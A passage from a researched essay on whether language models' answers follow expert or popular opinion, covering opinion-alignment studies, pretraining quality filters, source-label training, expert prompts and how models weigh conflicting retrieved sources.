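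In a third study's scenario, a salesperson promises a consumer that there are no fees, and the consumer then finds a $2.99 payment fee in the fine print. Earlier researchers had asked both laypeople and people from Harvard and Yale law schools how far the consumer had consented, how fair the fee was and whether a court would enforce it. Overall, five of the eight models were closer to the laypeople and three to the lawyers, a split that could easily be chance. Arbel had also told the models to answer as ordinary Americans, which tended to move them towards the lay answers.

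The first two studies are more interesting because they show that a test of whether a model can state the specialist view may not predict what it does when the question is about something else. Arbel points out that models can recite the legal rule for negligence, so they had learned what specialists say. But when they had to judge a case without being asked for the rule, they reasoned more like the public. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since legal standards often depend on what a reasonable person would think.

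### Which part of the public

Models don't always agree with most people, either. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, tested 35 models on 4,407 everyday statements that 2,046 people had rated. The score combines how often a respondent, human or model, agrees with the majority and how often it correctly predicts the majority's opinion. Twenty-five models scored below the median person, and the best scored higher than 64.5% of people. A model can evidently learn the popular answer and give a different one. For example, Claude 3 Opus disagreed with "Eighty percent of success is showing up", which 12 of 21 people accepted, but predicted that most people would agree.

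Some groups' opinions are also closer to the models' than others. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls and compared the results with the answers of 60 demographic groups. These are some of the scores for an OpenAI base model and a later OpenAI model with post-training, where 1 would be a perfect match:

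| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base model's answers were closest to those of moderates and people with low incomes. After post-training, OpenAI's models were closest to liberals and to people with high incomes and more education. All the models matched people over 65 and widowed people poorly. These results are consistent with the makeup of the raters OpenAI described in an earlier paper, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost none over 65. However, OpenAI hasn't published who rated answers for its commercial models.

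The scores fell for every group after post-training, but this drop is easy to misread because the measure compares whole distributions of answers. Suppose a group splits 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four options that run from "a great deal" to "not at all". A model that has no information about the group and gives each option 25% would score 0.83, while a model that always gives the group's most common answer would score 0.67.

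The smallest base model, ada, had the highest score for every income and ideology group that Santurkar and colleagues list, which suggests that vague answers raised its scores. Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. The order of the groups within each column is therefore better evidence than the differences between columns.

Later studies mostly agree about the direction. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) summarises several that found models' answers closer to Western values and left-leaning opinions, and less varied than people's, especially after instruction training. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tested the scoring models that developers use in post-training and found that these also consistently favoured some groups' opinions. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that models closely matched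 opinion in only a few countries, and that the match improved when researchers asked in the language of the country's own questionnaire.

Post-training can also move a model's views away from those of people in general. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave models a psychological questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored within the human range on three of the four scales and just below it on "enticing". The post-trained version rated the world as significantly less good, safe and alive. Eight newer assistants averaged below the human mean on all four scales.

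None of this makes the models' opinions more expert. A well-paid graduate usually knows no more than anyone else about arthritis or gravitational waves, and there may be no expert answer to whether the world is safe. A model that resembles educated liberals could be right where they tend to follow specialists and wrong where they share a misconception, and comparing its answers with opinion polls can't distinguish these cases.

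### The argument that chatbots favour experts

Several writers argued in early 2026 that chatbots will strengthen the influence of experts. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces the term "technocratising" to an essay that the philosopher Dan Williams published on 3 March. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes the essay's thesis that social media moved power away from experts, while language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion". According to Hvylya's *Philosopher explained how LLMs could undo the damage*, Williams says that social media platforms rewarded division and negativity, whereas companies build chatbots to be accurate and balanced. Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) adds that AI companies, unlike social media companies, have a financial reason to spread accurate information.

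This is a stronger argument than Collins's, because it doesn't need specialists to dominate the corpus. Even if most of the training text on a subject is wrong, a company that would lose customers over bad answers could still correct the model in post-training. But customers will leave only over errors they discover. A programmer soon finds out that code doesn't run, while someone with arthritis may never learn that a magnet did nothing.

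Burn-Murdoch took tens of thousands of Americans' answers on policy and society from the Cooperative Election Study, a large political survey, and tested how conversations with chatbots might change such views. On average, Grok steered conversations towards the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left. All four nudged people with extreme positions towards more moderate ones. The result held even when the chatbot knew the user's politics, which partly answers the worry that chatbots tell people what they want to hear.

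However, James Rosen-Birch explains in UnHerd (2026) that the users in these conversations were simulated by language models, and that Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final opinion as 80% of the original position plus 20% of the chatbot's. Rosen-Birch objects that the study cited for the 20% tested chatbots instructed to persuade, so it doesn't show how far an ordinary conversation shifts someone's opinion.

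The formula also guarantees part of the result. If two hardliners start at −9 and +9 on a scale from far left to far right, and a chatbot at −2 gives both the same answer, the formula moves them to −7.6 and +6.8, so the gap between them shrinks from 18 to 14.4. The gap would shrink by the same amount if the chatbot were at −10, so the convergence comes from the formula, whatever the chatbot's views. Burn-Murdoch did measure where the chatbots stand, and they are less extreme than hardliners on both sides.

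A moderate answer also isn't necessarily the one experts would give. If economists have an answer on rent control, there is no reason to expect it to fall halfway between the parties' positions. Grok and GPT moved most people in opposite directions, so on a question with a clear expert answer, at least one of them must sometimes have moved people away from it. The finding about conspiracy theories is better evidence for Williams's view, because the expert answer there is clear and the chatbots gave it more reliably than people who post on social media.

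Whether people believe the answers is a separate matter. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), researchers had GPT-4.1 argue for the consensus among academic economists, and it persuaded people less when they saw it as politically biased. The researchers told the model which side to take, so the experiment doesn't show that it would have defended the economists unprompted. In LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds*, persuasion researchers caution that chatbots are most persuasive in long conversations full of information, which may be hard to produce outside an experiment.

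Accurate answers can still be slanted. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, describes an experiment in which summaries of historical events shifted readers' political opinions even though the facts were right. A model's summary can include only some of the facts, and historians would not all choose the same ones.

The effect on the public also depends on what chatbots replace. In a UK survey from July 2026, people trusted language models more than social media and traditional news, but on most topics less than experts, online search, or friends and family (Enock and Margetts, 2026, *Large Language Models in the UK*). Someone who asks a chatbot about vaccines will probably hear more of what doctors think if they would otherwise have scrolled through social media, but may hear less if they would otherwise have asked a doctor.

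The advantage over search may be small. The UK AI Security Institute found that about one in eight voters used chatbots for information around the 2024 general election. Those who looked up political issues with a chatbot learned roughly as much as people who used a search engine.

The evidence for Williams's view comes mostly from prominent controversies. National political surveys include a question because many people already argue about it. By then, specialists have usually replied in public, journalists have reported their replies, and AI companies have had a reason to check their models' answers. The results above on less prominent questions, such as magnet therapy, the English share of the web and the limits of LIGO, are less encouraging.

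A fairer test would start from systematic reviews that contradict most web pages, on subjects too minor to have attracted an organised rebuttal. Researchers could ask current models neutral questions and sort the results by how many pages debunk each popular belief. If the models' answers agreed with the reviews even where almost nobody had written against the popular belief, there would be a much stronger case that models generally favour expertise.

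## Changing the weights: filtering, source labels, prompts and retrieval

If a developer gives one kind of source more influence and the model's answers change, then that source's weight affected the answers. This is better evidence of cause than questioning a finished model provides. Developers can choose which pages to use for training, how often to repeat them, and whether to label their sources. After training, a user can ask for a specialist's answer, or a search tool can add chosen documents to the prompt.

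### What quality filters reward

Developers of large models commonly score web pages for quality and train only on the better ones. FineWeb-Edu, a well-known dataset filtered this way, contains 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in FineWeb. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), its developers had Llama 3 70B score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Scoring every page this way would have cost too much, so they trained a far smaller model to predict the scores. The smaller model converts a page into numbers that summarise its content and computes a weighted sum of them. FineWeb-Edu keeps the pages whose rounded score is at least 3.

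The instructions to Llama 3 determine what counts as quality. A page earns its first point for basic information on an educational topic, its third for introducing key concepts from school curricula, and its fifth for being perfectly suited to teaching in primary or grade school. No point depends on whether the page is correct. The developers aimed at school level so that Llama 3 wouldn't favour highly technical pages such as arXiv abstracts. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) applies the same instructions to other languages and adds only the name of the language.

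The filter does improve test scores. FineWeb's developers compared models with 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 350 billion tokens. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised the score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a test of school science, from 46% to 57%. Since the amount of text was the same, the gains came from the choice of pages. But these tests cover textbook knowledge, and a model can improve on them without changing its answer on magnet therapy.

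Although the filter selects for school-level text, it seems to help with specialist text too, probably because a clear lesson for pupils is more like a research paper than a product page is. The FineWeb-Edu model predicted research papers and Wikipedia better than the FineWeb model did, but it was worse at predicting Reddit, 4chan and general web pages.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) examines filters that learn to separate a high-quality set of text from a low-quality one. Much of their benefit to models comes from removing bad pages, because they select text that is far from the bulk of the low-quality set. The benefit doesn't come from making the training text more like the high-quality set, and in some cases a model trained on the filtered text even beat one trained on the high-quality set. Such filters should work well against spam, but less well against a polished article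 claiming that magnets relieve arthritis.

Style can also raise a page's score. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% of the pages went from failing the filter to passing it, a large share for a filter that keeps only about 9% of FineWeb's tokens. Two other filters gave similar results.

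Some of this increase may be justified, since a rewrite can remove clutter and make a page more useful for training, but it doesn't make the page's claims any truer. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also asked students to score 100 pages using the FineWeb-Edu instructions. On average, the students scored the pages 0.77 points lower than the language model did. The researchers had chosen pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the difference on ordinary pages may be smaller.

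A filter that prefers one style of writing also favors the people who write that way. Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3 and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. It gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. Its scores for professional news didn't correlate with how factually reliable the outlets were.

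Filters can select specialist writing instead. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) changes the intended reader of the FineWeb-Edu scale from a school pupil to a medical student or clinician. The scale now gives one point for specific, dense medical content and its last point for expert synthesis or practical guidance. This comes closer to weighting text by expertise, but a language model still assigns the scores from the text alone, so a confident synthesis of bad trials could earn the last point.

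### Repeating the best pages

Olmo 3's developers varied how often the model saw each web page, rather than just keeping or dropping it. They sorted pages into 24 topics, scored each page for quality, and divided every topic into 20 tiers by score, with higher tiers appearing more often in training. In their illustration, the lowest 40% of pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times, the maximum they allowed. In a separate test that required 250 billion tokens from a pool of a trillion, repeating the top 5% gave better results than using the best quarter once.

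The quality score came from a classifier trained to distinguish good examples from ordinary web text, which served as the bad examples. The good examples were instruction data, conversations with chatbots, and answers from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. A top-tier page therefore reads like a helpful answer to a layperson, and specialists rarely write that way for each other. This affects only the web pages, since academic PDFs had a separate share of the corpus.

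The developers used benchmarks to decide how much of each topic to include. They trained many tiny models on different mixtures, measured how well each predicted the right answers to benchmark questions, and estimated which mixture would do best. The resulting mixture had a far larger share of science and software than the web does. Experts may influence the mixture indirectly if they wrote the benchmark answers. But on a disputed subject that no benchmark covers, this method doesn't favour the pages that are right.

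The earlier example of 900 popular pages, 80 forum threads and 20 specialist papers gives a rough idea of how much repetition can help. Suppose, generously, that all 20 papers appear seven times, that the 400 dropped documents are all popular pages, and that everything else appears once. The model is then trained on 500 popular pages, 80 threads and the equivalent of 140 papers. If the dropped pages are as accurate as the other popular pages, the probability of the right answer after a neutral prompt rises from 0.32 to 0.44. Because that is still below one half, a model choosing between two possible answers at near-zero temperature would still be wrong every time.

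If all 400 dropped pages had given the wrong answer, the probability would rise to 0.60, and the model would always be right. So the benefit depends heavily on whether pages with higher quality scores are more often correct on the disputed question, which the usual benchmarks barely measure.

TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions, comes closer. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens from a web corpus. An extra round of quality filtering raised the TruthfulQA score from 35.2% to 37.8%. Training on 50% more text without the extra filter also gave 37.8%. With 817 questions and one training run per model, a difference of this size could easily be chance.

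### Labelling sources during training

Developers can also keep weaker sources but mark where each document came from. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this in a study of how many facts a model can store. They trained small models on biographies of invented people, with each useful fact appearing 100 times in varied wording. They added seven times as much junk, which consisted of biographies from a pool of 100 million other people. Most of these people never appeared in training, so the model could learn almost nothing about them.

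The junk reduced the amount of useful knowledge the models stored by a factor of up to 20, although they saw each useful fact as often as before. Repeating the useful facts more often reduced the loss. Compared with 100 exposures and no junk, the models trained with junk stored about a third as much after 300 exposures and about three-quarters as much after 1,000.

Junk that repeatedly described the same 1,000 people, however, did no harm. This suggests that a widely repeated myth doesn't stop a model from learning unrelated specialist facts. The model can still learn the myth instead of the right answer on the myth's own subject, but this experiment didn't test that because it had no conflicting claims.

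Allen-Zhu and Li then put a special token at the start of every useful biography. This cut the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and with 300 exposures it removed the loss entirely. They compare the token to putting "wikipedia.org" at the start of each Wikipedia paragraph, and argue that a model could learn which sites are rich in knowledge without anyone identifying them. However, the useful biographies were as fictional as the junk, and differed in that their facts recurred. A label should therefore help a model just as much to learn false claims that a website keeps repeating. The experiments above on trust learned from agreement point to the same risk.

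Gao and colleagues tested source labels on real web text. Their method, MeCo, puts each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training. The model receives the label as context but doesn't have to predict it. The last 10% of training has no labels, so that the model also works without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 56.7% over ten tests, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text. The ordinary model needed 50% more text to reach the same score.

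About half of the gain came from OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, while the MMLU score rose only from 36.1% to 36.3%. The TruthfulQA score rose from 35.2% to 38.5%, also in a single run.

Gao and colleagues also replaced each domain name with a random string, so that all Wikipedia pages began with the same string. The average score was still 56.7%. The labels therefore seem to work mainly by showing which documents belong together, and the name doesn't need to indicate that a site is respectable. Short topic labels written by a language model did almost as well, at 56.6%. Labels that gave only the ending of the address, such as "org", helped less.

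In a later study, *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) couldn't reproduce MeCo's gain, possibly because they used different data, models and testing software. Their method mixed labelled and unlabelled documents throughout training. With full web addresses as labels, a model trained this way needed 60 billion tokens to match the score an ordinary model reached after 100 billion.

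But this gain appeared only when the prompt included five worked examples. The labelled model then scored 47.8% and the ordinary one 46.7%. With no examples, the scores were 46.9% and 46.7%. The paper also cites work by Higuchi and colleagues in which labels made models worse at short prompts, possibly because a short prompt contains too little evidence about which group of documents it resembles. If so, labels may do little for someone who asks a one-line question.

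Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, then tested more detailed labels with the same kind of model. These are the average scores on nine tests with five worked examples:

| Label before each document | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| FineWeb-Edu quality score, rounded to a whole number | 46.6% |
| FineWeb-Edu quality score, to one decimal place | 47.3% |
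| Topic and format, from fixed lists | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, in a language model's own words | 47.3% |

Only detailed labels helped. The rounded quality score was coarse, with just three possible values, because the corpus excluded pages that scored below 3. Combining the web address with the detailed quality score sped up early training but gave no lasting advantage over either label alone.

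All these gains are on general tests. None of the studies labelled a careful minority source, trained a model on its dispute with a popular majority, and checked which side the model took. Labels could plausibly help in such disputes by making specialists easier to recognise as a group, which mattered in Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiment. After a neutral question, though, popular pages would still have most of the weight.

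### Asking for a specialist

A prompt gives more weight to the sources whose text it resembles, so asking for a specialist's answer should in theory help. Gao and colleagues tested a related idea by putting a web address before each question. With no worked examples, their model trained with source labels scored 54.7% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Adding the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, raised the score to 60.9%, while adding 4chan's lowered it to 53.6%. The model had the same knowledge each time, so the named source changed how well it used what it knew.

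This effect seems much weaker in an ordinary model, trained without source labels. With five worked examples in the prompt, adding a suitable web address raised the labelled model's average score from 56.7% to 57.2%, but the ordinary model's only from 55.7% to 55.8%. Adding Wikipedia's address did make the ordinary model's free writing less toxic. So naming a better source may improve the tone of an ordinary model's output while hardly affecting its accuracy.

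Asking a model for an expert's view could have a similar weakness. Rheumatology papers don't open by saying that the author is a leading rheumatologist, and text that does may be advertising. For a base model, technical wording in the question is probably better evidence of a specialist source than an impressive job title. In an assistant, the effect also depends on post-training. Raters who can't assess the medical content can still tell whether an answer sounds like a doctor's, so training may reward medical vocabulary more reliably than correct conclusions.

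In the studies described in earlier sections, giving models an expert role hardly changed their advice on computer security, but giving them the role of an ordinary American tended to move their answers to Arbel's legal cases towards the lay view. Joshi and colleagues' further training on truthful answers had a larger effect, though mainly on TruthfulQA itself.

A direct test would use questions on which popular and expert answers differ, and compare the model's conclusions with and without a request for a specialist's answer. Scoring would need to be based on the conclusions and not the style, since a more technical answer can easily look more expert.

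### When retrieved sources disagree

Many assistants now search for documents and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval. A search that returned the three reviews of the magnetic knee band could correct a model that had learned from 500 reprints of the press release. But if the search returned mostly reprints, the model would have to weigh the sources in the prompt.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how source labels affect the answers of 13 open models. Each prompt contained two tables about a fictional person, place or thing that differed in one detail, such as a nationality. The researchers attributed each table to an invented source and asked which detail was right. They measured how much the attributions changed the probability of each answer, compared with the same tables without sources. They also reversed the order of the tables, because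 models often favour a particular position.

Every model gave more weight to a table with a source than to one without. Overall, they ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers, but an academic title made only a slight difference. The models had therefore learned something about reputation, but showed little sign of giving extra weight to expertise. Schuster and colleagues didn't test research papers or specialist bodies as sources.

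Repetition outweighed reputation. The researchers set a government agency against social media and presented the social media claim in three ways:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two copies of the table, from two different users | 34 points |
| Two copies of the table, from the same user | 30 points |
| One copy of the table, naming both users | 6 points |

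Every model switched to the social media claim when it was repeated in either way, but stayed with the government's claim when a single copy of the social media claim named two users. By Goldman's standard, a second independent user may add evidence, but the same user posting twice adds none. The models did nearly the opposite, responding strongly to extra copies of the text and only weakly to an extra person behind it. Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard simple repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

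Schuster and colleagues then trained a model to ignore repetition. They kept a frozen copy of Gemma 3 4B as a teacher and adjusted a second copy, the student, to minimise

0.2 × D(teacher, one copy ‖ student, one copy) + 0.8 × D(teacher, one copy ‖ student, repeated copy),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the theory section. The first term keeps the student's ordinary answers close to the teacher's. The second makes the student answer a prompt with a repeated table as the teacher would answer it without the repetition.

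Training used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, but the student also improved on government and social media sources. Training and a prompt about credibility together cut the effect of repeating a social media claim from 33.2 points to 7.2. Without repetition, the preference for government over social media rose from 3.4 points to 9.1. When a government source was compared with no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79%, and the model kept 73% of its original preference for the government.

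The fix worked on one small model with simple tables. The researchers note that deleting the duplicate would also have worked in that setting. Real search results are harder because many copies are reworded. The models also had to choose an answer without first reasoning through the evidence.

### Recognising a bad source and still using it

Models that can reason should find it easier to apply what they know about sources. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) checked this with a test of media literacy. They generated documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources such as *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, *The New York Times*, 4chan and a fan fiction site. They labeled each document with a web address or a note that the source was unknown, and told the model in the prompt to disregard untrustworthy documents.

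The first task gave the model a question that only an untrustworthy document answered, so it should have declined to answer. The second gave it a trustworthy document and an untrustworthy one that disagreed about a number. The third asked for a factual summary based on one document of each kind. These are the ranges of error rates with 4chan, fan fiction and unattributed text as the untrustworthy source:

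| Model | Repeated the only, untrustworthy source | Failed to give the trustworthy answer in a conflict | Used untrustworthy claims in a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99–100% | 10–28% | 20–46% |
| o4-mini | 96–100% | 1–7% | 24–42% |
| o3 | 99–100% | 1–28% | 41–56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37–71% | 3–16% | 5–25% |

The last three models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and they did much better than GPT-4o when two sources disagreed. The 28% error rate for o3 comes from a single pairing, and its other rates in that task were 8% or lower. Reasoning helped less with summaries, where o3 did worse than GPT-4o. Larger models in the same family were not consistently better than smaller ones.

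In a version with real news articles, the researchers inserted conflicting details into pairs of stories, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site. GPT-4o failed to give the Reuters answer 29% of the time and Gemini 24%. Many of Gemini's failures were refusals to answer. In one refusal, it correctly identified the Reuters document as more trustworthy but still did not give the colour of Colin Powell's shirt.

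Every model could identify the better sources when asked directly, so lack of knowledge wasn't the main problem. In its reasoning for one summary, Gemini described fan fiction as creative writing that should be treated with caution, but the summary still included a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that existed only in the story. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at acting on such judgments.

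Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that models struggle partly because ordinary training mixes documents from all kinds of sources without labelling where they came from. They propose training with source labels as a possible remedy. The labelled models they cite were small and had no modern post-training, so the proposal still needed to be tested on a capable assistant.
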